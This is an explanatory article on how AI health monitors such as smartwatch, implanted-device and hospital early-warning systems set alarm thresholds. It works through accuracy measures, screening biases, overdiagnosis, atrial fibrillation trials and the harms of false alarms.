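# How AI health monitors should decide when to raise an alarm

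## What an AI health monitor does, and the numbers that describe its alarms

An AI health monitor repeatedly reads data about a person's body and can raise an alarm without being asked. The data may come from a light sensor on the back of a watch, a defibrillator implanted in the chest, or the vital signs that nurses enter in a hospital record. From these data, the monitor calculates a risk score, which estimates how likely some condition or event is, and it raises an alarm when the score passes a set value, called the threshold. An alarm can be any signal that somebody is supposed to act on, such as a loud tone beside an intensive-care bed or a line of text on a phone.

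Such monitors are common. Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues estimate that there are about half a billion smartwatches with an optical pulse sensor, or one for every sixteen people (*What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?*, 2025).

### Who receives the alarm, and how fast they must act

A consumer watch warns its wearer, and the time the wearer has to respond depends on the condition. The hypertension feature that Apple (2025) describes checks for chronic high blood pressure and produces a result once every 30 days. Chronic high blood pressure does its damage over years, so a wearer loses little by seeing a doctor next week instead of today.

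Google's Pixel Watch 3 has a feature that works on a scale of seconds. Loss of Pulse Detection looks for cardiac arrest in people who have nobody nearby to call for help. Each minute without resuscitation cuts the chance of survival by 7–10%, according to *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* (Shah and Sunshine, 2025). The feature aims to detect the loss of pulse in under a minute. The watch then vibrates and sounds an alarm, and after 35 seconds without a response it tries to call emergency services, because a wearer whose heart has stopped cannot act on the alarm.

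A hospital ward system warns staff about patients who are getting worse, often between rounds of observations. One example, eCARTv5, estimates the risk that a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025, *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*). Staff usually have hours to respond. Some wards also put wearable sensors on patients, and hospitals handle the resulting alarms differently. *From perception to response* (Dong and Yang, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of these sensors. In one, alarms went to the nurse's phone and then to the unit manager if nobody dealt with them. In others, the hospital removed the alarms and had nurses read the trends twice a shift.

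Bedside monitors in intensive care track heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen continuously, and sound an alarm when a value crosses a limit. Staff may have only seconds or minutes to respond. In *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025) counted nearly 13.5 million alarm starts in the intensive-care units of one German university hospital between August 2019 and June 2021, although only one unit's logs covered the whole period. They cite earlier findings that fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms are actionable, meaning that staff need to intervene within a set time to prevent or counter a decline. An alarm that isn't actionable isn't necessarily false, because a patient's heart rate can cross the limit without the patient needing any intervention.

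The last kind monitors patients at home and reports to a clinic. HeartLogic is software in implanted defibrillators for people with heart failure, whose hearts pump too weakly and who tend to accumulate fluid. *Invasive and Non-Invasive Remote Patient Monitoring Devices for Heart Failure* explains that a bedside communicator uploads the readings and the system computes an index from 0 to 100 each day. In the French study by Garcia, Gras and colleagues (2025), *Impact and safety of remote monitoring of heart failure patients*, clinics checked the index weekly and contacted patients when it reached 16. Reaching that threshold signals a raised risk of a heart-failure event within about 34 days, according to Calvanese, D'Amore and colleagues (2026) in *Integrating remote CIED monitoring into heart failure care*, so a clinic that takes a few days to respond can still act in time.

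Device makers have formal terms for these differences, set by the International Organization for Standardization and described in *Design of a novel multifunction decision support/alerting system for in-patient acute care*. Harm is "immediate" if it usually develops too fast for anyone to correct it by hand, "prompt" if there is usually time to do so, and "delayed" if there is even more time. The hospital system in that paper bases each alarm's priority on this class and on how bad the result could be if the alarm were ignored.

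### From a sensor reading to a human response

Apple and the US device regulator, the FDA (2025), have both published how the hypertension feature works. Roughly every two hours, the watch records 60 seconds of light reflected from the wrist, which varies as blood pulses through the skin. It keeps the sample only if its motion sensor shows that the wearer was sitting still. Software reduces the pulse wave to a set of features, and a separate model converts those features into a risk score for that minute. The phone averages the scores over 30 days, excluding those from sleep, then compares the average with the threshold and notifies the wearer if it is high enough. *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), describes the advice that comes with the notification, which is to measure blood pressure at home for seven days and then consult a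 doctor.

The two middle steps use machine learning, in which software fits its own rules to examples. The model that extracts features was trained on recordings from more than 86,000 people, which included no blood pressure values. The scoring model was trained on data from more than 9,800 people who also took blood pressure readings with a cuff at home. The later steps, an average and a comparison, need no machine learning. Apple's developers chose the threshold and then locked the algorithm, so it does not change as new data arrive.

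Other monitors rely on machine learning to different degrees. The Pixel Watch checks for a lost pulse in three steps, the second of which uses a learned model. A simple rule first looks for a sudden large drop in the pulse signal while the arm is still. If the rule is met, the model estimates the probability of a lost pulse, and extra light sensors then check that no weak pulse remains. eCARTv5 relies almost entirely on a learned model. It feeds 97 inputs, including age, laboratory results and the highest breathing rate of the past day, into gradient-boosted trees, a large set of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. It computes a new score whenever a new observation enters the record. Many intensive-care alarms use no machine learning and sound when a measurement crosses a limit.

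Even with a good model, a monitor can fail because of faulty sensor data or what happens after an alarm reaches staff. Dong and Yang describe a ward study of a chest patch that sent an alarm when heart rate, breathing rate or temperature stayed outside fixed limits for at least 14 minutes. Of its 972 alarms, 878 were about the equipment, not the patient. Reviewers judged 33 of the remaining 94 correct and 41 false, and could not classify the other 20. Once staff see an alarm, they may reasonably do nothing. Garcia and colleagues recorded 406 alarms among 309 patients in a year, and 55.9% of them led to no action, mostly because the clinician judged the patient stable. Staff may also fail to respond. In a trial of 400 patients that Dong and Yang include, 28% of the monitored patients' records showed no acknowledgement of an alarm or response to it.

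### How a monitor differs from a screening test

In screening, somebody decides to check for a condition over a set period and gets a result. The Swedish STROKESTOP trial, which Johnson and colleagues use for comparison, offered people aged 75 and 76 a handheld heart-rhythm recorder to use twice a day for 14 days. The organisers chose an age group in which atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, is fairly common.

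A watch monitors whoever bought it, and most users are not wondering about their heart when an alarm arrives. The 419,297 participants in the Apple Heart Study had an average age of 41. The watch also keeps checking for as long as they wear it, and each check is another chance of a false alarm for a healthy wearer.

The hypertension feature also differs from a screening test in that it sends a message only when it finds a suspicious pattern, while a screening test reports a result whether or not it finds anything. A wearer with hypertension can receive no message because their score stayed below the threshold or because the watch gathered too little data to judge. After a year without a message, they may well conclude that nothing is wrong. In Apple's validation study, 344 of the 585 participants with hypertension received no notification. The FDA's indications for use state, "The absence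 of a notification does not indicate the absence of hypertension."

Gaps in measurement add to this. The rhythm check in the Apple Heart Study sampled the pulse for one minute every two hours, switched to every 15 minutes after an irregular sample, and raised an alarm when five out of six samples were irregular. Continuous atrial fibrillation would have to last at least an hour and a quarter to set off the alarm, and movement suspends the sampling. A forty-minute episode can go unrecorded. Johnson and colleagues worry about a false sense of security, and the Fitbit Heart Study supports their concern, since only 67.6% of the people whose ECG patch detected atrial fibrillation had a notification at the time.

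### The accuracy measures, worked through on 10,000 wearers

Suppose that 10,000 people wear a monitor and 100 of them have the condition it looks for. The base rate, which is how common the condition is among the people monitored before any alarm, is therefore 1%. The monitor checks everyone once.

The monitor's sensitivity, the share of people with the condition who get an alarm, is 90%. Of the 100 wearers with the condition, 90 get an alarm and 10 do not (missed warnings). The monitor's specificity, the share of people without the condition who get no alarm, is 95%. The other 5% of the 9,900 healthy wearers, or 495 people, get a false alarm.

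That makes 585 alarms, of which 90 are right. The share of alarms that are right, called the positive predictive value, is 90 ÷ 585, or about 15%. It is this low even though the monitor is working properly, because healthy wearers outnumber those with the condition by 99 to 1. Only a small share of healthy wearers get a false alarm, but that is still more people than the monitor correctly alerts. Its alarms would be right more often in a group where the condition was more common. The absence of an alarm is very reliable in this example, since only 10 of the 9,415 people who get no alarm have the condition.

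Sensitivity and specificity both depend on where the developer sets the threshold. The wearers and their risk scores are the same in every row of the table, and only the threshold changes. The figures in the outer rows are also invented.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alarms | Missed warnings | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 97% | 85% | 97 | 3 | 1,485 | 6% |
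| As above | 90% | 95% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Higher | 70% | 99% | 70 | 30 | 99 | 41% |

With a lower threshold, the monitor detects seven more people with the condition but sends false alarms to 990 more healthy people. With a higher threshold, it sends false alarms to 396 fewer people but misses 20 more who are ill. If the scores stay the same, changing the threshold cannot reduce both false alarms and missed cases.

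The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows this trade-off for every possible threshold. It plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate, which is 100% minus specificity, on the horizontal axis. The rows of the table are three points on one such curve. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy people who get an alarm, which is 5% in the main example. It is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which is 85% in that example.

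Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It measures the quality of the score but doesn't determine where on the curve a monitor should operate. Apple chose a point that favours specificity, with 92.3% specificity and 41.2% sensitivity in its validation study.

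Developers of models for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have arrived at very different combinations of specificity and sensitivity. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, cite one model with 98% specificity and 26% sensitivity and another with 64% specificity and 90% sensitivity. Among the 10,000 wearers, rates like the first model's would give 26 true alarms and 198 false ones, while rates like the second's would give 90 true alarms and 3,564 false ones.

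Hospital data show the same trade-off within a single system. When Churpek and colleagues raised the eCARTv5 threshold from 93 to 97, on a scale of 0 to 100, the positive predictive value rose from 9.0% to 14.2%, but sensitivity fell from 51.8% to 38.6%. The median time from alarm to event fell from 16 hours to 5. Improving both sensitivity and positive predictive value requires a better score. The National Early Warning Score, a widely used points system based on vital signs, has an area under the curve of 0.766 in the same data, compared with 0.834 for eCARTv5. At its usual lower threshold, its sensitivity is 49.7%, close to that of eCARTv5 at 93, but only 5.4% of its alarms are correct.

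Buyers can't rank the three monitors by comparing 41%, 52% and 67%, because the researchers counted different things. Apple counted people. Churpek and colleagues counted individual scores, with a median of 46 observations per hospital stay in the data behind these figures. Garcia and colleagues counted hospital admissions. An alarm preceded 16 of 24 unplanned admissions for heart failure, a sensitivity of 67%, and an alarm counted if it was active at any point in the 34 days before admission.

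## Checking that an earlier warning would help

A monitor could score perfectly on all the accuracy measures above and still help nobody, because a correct alarm is useful only if it lets someone do something they could not do just as well later.

Health services faced this problem in screening programmes long before wearable monitors existed. Wilson and Jungner (1968), in *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, a report for the World Health Organization, listed ten conditions for a worthwhile programme, including an early stage that a test can detect, an accepted treatment, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. For an alarm, these conditions mean that finding the disease earlier has to change what someone does, and that change has to leave the person being monitored better off than if they had waited for symptoms.

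### Why early detection looks better than it is

Comparing people whose condition a monitor found with people who went to a doctor because they felt ill can't show whether an earlier warning helps. The first group nearly always does better, but it would do better even if the treatment were useless, for three reasons.

Lead-time bias occurs when survival looks longer only because it is counted from an earlier diagnosis. Suppose 100 people have a disease that causes symptoms at 67 and kills them at 70. Without a monitor, they are diagnosed at 67 and none is alive five years later. A monitor that detects the disease at 62 raises five-year survival to 100%, but they all still die at 70, having known about the disease for eight years instead of three.

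Length bias arises because slow disease stays detectable for longer, so a check is more likely to catch it. For example, a condition might have two forms, each of which starts in 50 people a year. The slow form is detectable for ten years before it causes symptoms, and the fast form for one year. On any given day, 500 people have detectable slow disease and 50 have detectable fast disease, so a single check of everyone finds ten slow cases for each fast one. If 90% of people with the slow form survive and 20% with the fast form do, survival is about 84% among the cases found by the check and 55% among all cases, even though the check changed no one's outcome.

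Overdiagnosis, which means correctly finding a condition that would never have harmed the person, is the extreme case. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people without monitors, symptoms lead to 20 diagnoses over ten years, and five of those patients die. In a group of the same size with monitors, there are 50 diagnoses and also five deaths. Survival among diagnosed patients is 90% with monitors and 75% without, but the monitors have saved nobody and have led to 30 healthy people being diagnosed.

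Overdiagnosis is easy to confuse with a false alarm. A better test after a false alarm shows that the condition is absent, but in overdiagnosis it confirms the condition. The doctor then treats it, and the patient stays well and has good reason to think the alarm saved them. Nobody can tell which patients were overdiagnosed, so researchers can detect overdiagnosis only by comparing whole groups and looking for a surplus of diagnoses.

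A randomised trial deals with all three problems if the researchers count deaths, strokes or other serious events from the day of randomisation, among everyone offered the monitor and everyone not offered it. Follow-up then starts at the same point for both groups, and both contain the same mix of slow and fast disease. Overdiagnosis appears as a surplus of diagnoses that persists for years without a matching fall in serious events.

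Continuous monitoring reduces length bias between patients, because a monitor that checks every day is less likely to miss fast-progressing disease than a scan every two years. But it also detects brief, mild episodes that occasional checks would have missed, which makes overdiagnosis more likely.

### What happened when countries looked for cancer early

South Korea began a national cancer screening programme in 1999. The programme did not cover thyroid cancer, but clinics offered an ultrasound scan of the neck for a small extra fee, and many people accepted. *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014) reported that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnosis in 2011 was 15 times the rate in 1993. Doctors diagnosed more than 40,000 people in 2011. Deaths from the disease stayed at 300 to 400 a year throughout.

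Nearly all of these patients had surgery, and about two-thirds had the whole thyroid removed, which means taking replacement hormone for life. In insurance records for more than 15,000 of them, 11% had damage to the glands that control calcium and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord. The scans were accurate, but small thyroid cancers are common in healthy adults, and most never grow enough to cause harm.

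The case for screening infants for neuroblastoma, a cancer of nerve tissue, looked much stronger. The tumour gives off chemicals that a laboratory can measure in urine, and children diagnosed before their first birthday do far better than those diagnosed later. Schilling, Spix and colleagues (2002), in *Neuroblastoma Screening at One Year of Age*, compared German states that offered the test with states that did not. Nearly 1.5 million children took it. The test detected 149 cancers and missed 55 that appeared later. Catching dangerous tumours in time should have made advanced disease rarer among the screened children, but the rate was 3.7 per 100,000, against 3.8 in the comparison states. The death rate was 1.3 per 100,000 among screened children and 1.2 in the comparison states. The researchers estimated that screening had produced about seven unnecessary diagnoses per 100,000 children.

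Many neuroblastomas in infants shrink without treatment, and the urine test mostly found those. The lethal kind tended to develop after the test. *Screening of Infants and Mortality Due to Neuroblastoma* (Woods, Gao et al., 2002) found no fall in deaths in Quebec either. Japan, however, had screened infants nationwide since the 1980s, and *Effectiveness of screening at 6 months of age for neuroblastoma* (Hiyama, Iehara et al., 2008) found lower death rates among children born there after screening began. But that study compared children born in different years, while treatment was improving, so the German and Canadian comparisons deserve more weight.

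Prostate cancer is harder to judge, because screening for it both saves lives and leads to overdiagnosis. Roobol, de Vos and colleagues (2025) followed 162,236 men for a median of 23 years in the *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening*. About half of the men were invited for repeated blood tests of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that often rises with the disease. The death rate from prostate cancer was 13% lower in the invited group. For every 1,000 men invited, there were about two fewer deaths from prostate cancer and 27 more diagnoses.

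This verdict depends a good deal on the length of follow-up. In the same trial, screening had averted one death for every 18 extra diagnoses after 16 years, and one for every 12 after 23 years. Prostate cancer grows slowly, so the averted deaths were still accumulating in the second and third decades, while some of the extra diagnoses turned out to be cancers that would have been found later anyway. A developer who stops counting after a year sees most of the extra diagnoses and almost none of the benefit. Even at 23 years, diagnoses of low-risk cancer were more than twice as common in the invited group, and most of those men probably gained nothing from them.

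### Telling useful detection from overdiagnosis

People who build monitors can't wait 23 years for an answer, but the Swedish MASAI trial of mammography provides a partial one sooner. Researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with the help of an AI system. The system scored each image for risk, sent most of the low-scoring ones to a single radiologist, and marked suspicious areas. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, at nearly the same recall rate.

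The extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 could be tumours that would soon have become dangerous or tumours that would never have caused harm. The rate of interval cancers can help distinguish the two. These are cancers found after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due, and they tend to grow fast. If AI finds dangerous tumours earlier, the rate should fall, whereas finding only more harmless ones should leave it unchanged.

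Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026, *The Lancet*) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, including fewer large cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). These results suggest that the AI's detection was useful, but only weakly. The trial was designed to show that AI was no worse, and the plausible range for the interval rate with AI ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The drop of about 0.2 interval cancers per 1,000 also accounts for only a seventh of the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 found with AI. The rest may be overdiagnosed, or they may be tumours that would have been found at the next mammogram, in which case the next screening round should find fewer cancers in the AI group.

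A monitor's developer can run the same check by counting serious events, such as strokes or emergency admissions, in people who had the monitor and received no alarm. These events are the counterpart of interval cancers. If a more sensitive version raises more correct alarms but these events stay just as common, the extra alarms are probably reaching people who were not in danger.

### Atrial fibrillation, the best-tested case

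In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of contracting. Blood can pool there and clot, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. The condition often comes and goes, and many people feel nothing. Anticoagulants, drugs that make blood clot less readily, prevent many of these strokes but increase bleeding. Atrial fibrillation therefore seems an ideal target for a monitor, and researchers have tested this idea in several randomised trials.

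The Danish LOOP trial, which Svendsen, Diederichsen and colleagues (2021) reported in *Implantable loop recorder detection of atrial fibrillation to prevent stroke*, monitored participants the most thoroughly. They were aged 70 to 90 and had at least one other risk factor for stroke. Surgeons placed a small recorder under the skin of a quarter of them to record heart rhythm continuously, and doctors recommended anticoagulants if an episode of atrial fibrillation lasted six minutes or more. Svennberg, Friberg and colleagues (2021) reported the results of STROKESTOP, the Swedish trial with the handheld recorder, in *Clinical outcomes in systematic screening for atrial fibrillation*. That trial invited half of those eligible to use the recorder and kept the other half as a control group.

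The American GUARD-AF trial used an adhesive ECG patch, worn for 14 days, in people aged 70 and over at 149 primary care practices (*Effect of Screening for Undiagnosed Atrial Fibrillation on Stroke Prevention*, 2024). EQUAL was the first randomised trial to test a watch with both an optical sensor and an ECG in older people at high risk of stroke. In *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch*, Van Steijn, Blommestijn and colleagues (2026) compared six months of watch monitoring with standard care at two Dutch centres.

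| Trial | People randomised | Monitoring | Atrial fibrillation diagnosed, monitored and usual care | Stroke, monitored and usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOOP | 6,004 | Implanted recorder, followed for about five years | 31.8% and 12.2% | 4.5% and 5.6% (includes clots in other arteries) |
| STROKESTOP | 28,768 | Handheld ECG for 14 days, followed for about seven years | 3.0% newly diagnosed among those who attended | No clear difference in strokes caused by clots |
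| GUARD-AF | 11,905 | ECG patch for 14 days, followed for about 15 months | 5% and 3.3% | 0.7% and 0.6% |
| EQUAL | 437 | Smartwatch for six months | 9.6% and 2.3% | One person and nobody |

LOOP is the most informative row. The recorder nearly tripled diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, and about 30% of the monitored group started anticoagulants, compared with 13% of the others. The monitored group had 20% fewer strokes, but the plausible range ran from 39% fewer to 5% more, so chance could explain the difference. Major bleeding was more common in the monitored group, at 4.3% against 3.5%, but chance could explain that too. If the additional episodes had carried the stroke risk that doctors associate with ordinary atrial fibrillation, treating that many more people should have prevented more strokes. The simplest explanation is that many of the episodes were too brief or too rare to matter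 much.

STROKESTOP found a small benefit from screening. After seven years, 31.9% of the invited group had had a stroke, another clot or serious bleeding, or had died, compared with 33.0% of the control group. The difference was only just statistically significant. Barely half of the people invited took part, which dilutes any effect. Those who took part did much better than the control group, but people who accept an invitation to screening are healthier to begin with, so that comparison is weak evidence that screening helped.

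GUARD-AF was a large trial, but its investigators called the result inconclusive. The pandemic stopped recruitment early and few people in either group had a stroke, so the plausible effect of screening ranged from 31% fewer strokes to 75% more. The European Society of Cardiology (2024) reports the investigators' view that screening should not become routine until it is clear whom to screen, how, and for how long. In a later British trial, AMALFI, older patients at moderate to high risk of stroke received patches by post. The long-term rise in diagnoses was modest, and half of the patients whose abnormal rhythm was detected by the patch spent little time in it, according to the European Society of Cardiology (2025).

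EQUAL's difference in diagnoses between groups is the most striking for a consumer device, partly because of the trial's design. Participants had a median age of 75 and wore the watch for at least 12 hours a day. They recorded a 30-second ECG whenever they had symptoms or the watch notified them of an irregular pulse, and two trained nurses reviewed the recordings within a day. TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* adds that 57% of the cases in the watch group caused no symptoms, while every case in the control group did. All the patients with a diagnosis started anticoagulants, so the alarm changed what doctors did, which is one of the two things to check.

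The EQUAL trial had no realistic chance of showing a difference in strokes, because it had only 219 people in the watch group and six months of follow-up. Its investigators acknowledge this.

Heartline is large enough to come closer to showing whether an earlier warning helps. Hills, Korjian and colleagues (2026) describe it as a randomised trial in Americans aged 65 and over who own an iPhone and have Medicare, the public insurance for older people. *The Heartline Experience* explains that three participants received an Apple Watch for every one who did not, and the trial was designed to study treatment and outcomes as well as diagnosis. TCTMD reports that it has more than 34,000 participants and dates its results to the American College of Cardiology meeting at the end of March 2026. Anyone deciding on a watch alarm should check those results for strokes and bleeding before looking at diagnoses.

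Other recent studies are narrower. The American Heart Association's *#ScientificSessions26 Late-Breaking Science announced* (2026), the programme for its November meeting, lists one smartwatch study, WATCH-LV, which concerns weak pumping by the heart's main chamber. Judging by its title, the study validates the watch's ECG and repeated monitoring at home rather than comparing health outcomes. UCSF's *Can AI Boost A-Fib Detection and Diagnose Over Standard Monitoring?* (2026) announced a trial that will give people with high blood pressure either an ordinary home cuff or one that also detects atrial fibrillation. The goal is to shorten the time to diagnosis. That would mean a longer lead time, but whether patients benefit depends on what treatment does for episodes found this way.

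### What treating a silent episode gains and costs

Two large trials tested whether an earlier warning would help. Both enrolled people whose pacemaker or other implanted device had recorded short episodes of fast or irregular rhythm in the heart's upper chambers, but whose ordinary ECG showed no atrial fibrillation. A very sensitive monitor would add similar people to the ordinary caseload.

In the NOAH-AFNET 6 trial, reported in *Anticoagulation with Edoxaban in Patients with Atrial High-Rate Episodes*, Kirchhof, Toennis and colleagues (2023) gave 2,536 patients either the anticoagulant edoxaban or a placebo, with aspirin for those who had another reason to take it. The patients had had atrial high-rate episodes lasting at least six minutes, with a median of 2.8 hours. The trial ended early, partly because of safety concerns. Each year 3.2% of the patients on edoxaban had a stroke, had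 another blocked artery or died from heart or vessel disease, compared with 4.0% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Each year 5.9% of the edoxaban group died from any cause or had a major bleed, compared with 4.5% of the others. Only about 1% of patients in either group had a stroke each year, so there were few strokes for the drug to prevent.

In the larger and longer ARTESiA trial, reported in *Apixaban for Stroke Prevention in Subclinical Atrial Fibrillation*, Healey, Lopes and colleagues (2024) followed 4,012 patients for an average of three and a half years. The patients had had episodes of atrial fibrillation lasting between six minutes and 24 hours. Half were assigned the anticoagulant apixaban and half aspirin. The rate of strokes and other blocked arteries was 0.78% a year with apixaban and 1.24% with aspirin. Among patients taking their assigned drug, the rate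 of major bleeding was 1.71% a year with apixaban and 0.94% with aspirin. For every 1,000 people treated for a year, apixaban would mean four to five fewer strokes or other blocked arteries and almost eight more major bleeds.

The two results fit together reasonably well, although they appear to conflict. NOAH-AFNET 6 recorded too few strokes to detect a reduction of the size seen in ARTESiA, but its estimate also points to fewer strokes with treatment. Treatment prevents strokes in these patients, but only a few, because few would have had one without it.

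Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how bad the events are. Apixaban roughly halved the strokes that killed or disabled people, and fatal bleeds were no more common with it than with aspirin (five against eight). A patient who fears a disabling stroke far more than a stomach bleed could reasonably choose apixaban. The answer also depends on the patient's other risks, which doctors add up in the CHA2DS2-VASc score. It gives points for age, sex, high blood pressure, diabetes, heart failure, vascular disease and previous stroke. Lopes, Granger and colleagues (2024) divided the ARTESiA patients by this score. Above 4 points, apixaban prevented about 1.3 strokes and caused about 0.7 major bleeds per 100 patients a year. Below 4, it prevented about 0.1 strokes and caused about 0.3 major bleeds.

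### Whether a watch alarm for atrial fibrillation passes

This evidence can be read as favouring the alarm. EBSCO's *Apple to Oranges*, a commentary for clinicians, argues that early detection is not overdiagnosis when earlier treatment meaningfully lowers risk, and that EQUAL's patients were the kind who could benefit. Doctors typically recommend anticoagulants for patients with atrial fibrillation whose estimated stroke risk is at least 2% a year. EQUAL selected people with other risk factors, which would put many of them in that range if they had atrial fibrillation.

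The opposing reading is that a 2% estimate overstates the danger of a short silent episode, because it comes from patients whose atrial fibrillation was frequent or persistent enough to show up in ordinary care. The strokes in the comparison groups of NOAH-AFNET 6 and ARTESiA support this reading, as does LOOP.

A rough calculation shows how much the benefit depends on which patients the watch finds. At the rates in EQUAL, giving watches to 1,000 similar people would lead to 73 extra diagnoses after six months. Hart, Pearce and Aguilar (2007), pooling older trials in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, found that the anticoagulant warfarin cut strokes by 64% in ordinary atrial fibrillation. If the 73 had a stroke risk of 2% a year, treatment that effective would prevent about one stroke a year. If they instead resembled ARTESiA's patients, treatment would prevent one stroke in about three years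 and cause one or two major bleeds in the same time. Both estimates somewhat overstate the watch's benefit, because some of the 73 would have been diagnosed later anyway, and for them the alarm adds only the months or years of treatment in between.

EQUAL's median CHA2DS2-VASc score was 3, so at least half of its participants were in the range where ARTESiA's patients gained least. This weakens the claim that they were at high risk in the sense that matters for treatment. But the disease that watches find may be more serious than what implanted recorders find, because recorders miss almost nothing, while watches sample intermittently and mainly miss short episodes. Uhe (2026), in *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration*, reports this pattern in patients who had recently had a stroke. A watch's low sensitivity may therefore protect its wearers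 from some overdiagnosis. However, EQUAL accepted any confirmed episode of 30 seconds or more as a diagnosis, and participants could record an ECG without waiting for a notification, so some of its cases may have been mild.

On balance, the case for the alarm is plausible in older people with several risk factors and weak in everyone else. None of these trials offers evidence that it benefits the average watch buyer, who is middle-aged. A 41-year-old with no other risk factors would not usually start anticoagulants even if the diagnosis were certain.

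### Questions to answer before building an alarm

Before choosing a sensor or a threshold, a developer should be able to write down what the recipient will do when the alarm arrives. If the answer is "see a doctor", the developer should also be able to say what the doctor will do. For atrial fibrillation, the notification leads to an ECG, then to an estimate of stroke risk, and only then to a decision about anticoagulants, and each step needs staff. Johnson and colleagues point out that offering ambulatory ECG monitoring to everyone with a watch notification would create vast amounts of data for someone to analyse. EQUAL had a team ready to read each recording within a day, so a company that sells the same watch without such a team is selling a different intervention.

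The developer should also be able to say who would benefit from that action, who may not be the people at highest risk of the condition. Atrial fibrillation is most common in the very old, but so are frailty and bleeding. The American College of Cardiology's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025) suggests that people aged 65 to 74 may benefit most, because bleeding is less likely at that age and a stroke takes away more years of healthy life. If only some wearers would benefit, the monitor can collect age and medical history at setup and alert only those wearers.

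The hardest thing to establish is what happens if the condition is found later, without the monitor. This is obvious for the watch feature that detects a lost pulse, because a person in cardiac arrest with nobody nearby will otherwise die. High blood pressure is less urgent, and a cuff reading at a routine appointment may find it a year or two later, so the alarm is most useful to people who never go to one. For short silent episodes of atrial fibrillation, the evidence comes from the usual-care groups in the trials. In LOOP, 94.4% of the people who received no recorder went more than five years without a stroke or a clot in another artery.

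## Counting the harm of false alarms and missed warnings

Even when an earlier warning would help, adjusting the alarm threshold to miss fewer warnings produces more false alarms, so developers need to know roughly how much harm each error does. A false alarm can harm the person who receives it, take up staff time and slow the response to the next patient's alarm. When a warning is missed, the patient loses the benefit that earlier treatment would have brought. Developers need to count overdiagnosis separately from false alarms, because in those cases the alarm is correct.

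### What a false alarm does to the person who receives it

The best evidence comes from mammography, because clinics record every result and researchers can follow the women for years. The equivalent of a false alarm is a false-positive recall, in which a radiologist sees something suspicious, the clinic calls the woman back for more tests, and she turns out not to have cancer.

A single mammogram seldom leads to a false recall, but women have many mammograms. In *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022) analysed nearly three million mammograms from 903,495 American women. They estimated that 50–56% of women screened every year for ten years would have at least one false recall, depending on the type of mammogram. About 11–12% would be advised at least once to have a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue for testing,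 although they had no cancer. For women screened every two years, the figures were 36–38% and about 7%.

Of every 100 false recalls in the same data, about 64 led only to more imaging, 23 to advice to come back for another scan in about six months, and 13 to a biopsy recommendation. Developers need a breakdown like this for any alarm, because the harm of a false alarm depends on what people do in response.

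About 2.5% of European women get a false-positive result from a single screening mammogram, compared with about 11% of American women, according to *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result*. Much of the gap probably comes from radiologists' choice of threshold, meaning how suspicious an image has to look before they recall someone. Even at the European rate, about one woman in five has had at least one false positive after ten screens.

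*Long-Term Psychosocial Consequences of False-Positive Screening Mammography* (Brodersen and Siersma, 2013) measured how long the distress lasts by following 272 Danish women with false-positive results, 174 with breast cancer and 864 with normal results. At the recall visit, before anyone had a diagnosis, women with false positives scored 5.8 points higher on a 0-to-18 anxiety scale than women with normal results, almost as large a gap as the 6.2 points for women with cancer. A month after the all-clear, the gap for women with false positives had shrunk to 2.4 points. Three years later, they still did slightly worse than women with normal results on all 12 measures, though the difference was statistically clear on only four.

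Some of the long-term findings are hard to interpret as harm. Six months after the all-clear, women with false-positive results scored about as high as women with cancer on a scale that measures changes in values and outlook. The scale scores changes for the better and for the worse the same way, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean harm. *Long-term psychosocial consequences of false-positive screening* (2023), a later Danish follow-up, surveyed 1,170 women after 12 to 14 years. Of its 14 measures, only the values scale showed a statistically clear difference between women with false-positive and normal results. On this evidence, distress is severe until the all-clear, much milder within a month, and detectable for about three years, but it is uncertain whether any effects last longer.

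A quicker all-clear may not reduce later distress. Heleno, Siersma and Brodersen (2015), in *Waiting time and the psychosocial consequences of false-positive mammography*, found no clear difference in later distress between women who got the all-clear at the recall visit and women who waited for it, some for more than 120 days. But a longer wait also meant more time in the worst period, before the all-clear, and this comparison does not count that time.

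False alarms can also put people off monitoring. *Association Between False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography* (2024) covers 3.5 million American mammograms. After a normal result, 76.9% of women returned within 9 to 30 months. The share was 1.9 percentage points lower after a false recall that needed only more imaging, 10 points lower after a biopsy recommendation, and 15.9 points lower after advice to come back early for another scan. Together with Ho and colleagues' breakdown of false recalls, these figures imply that about six fewer women return for every 100 false recalls.

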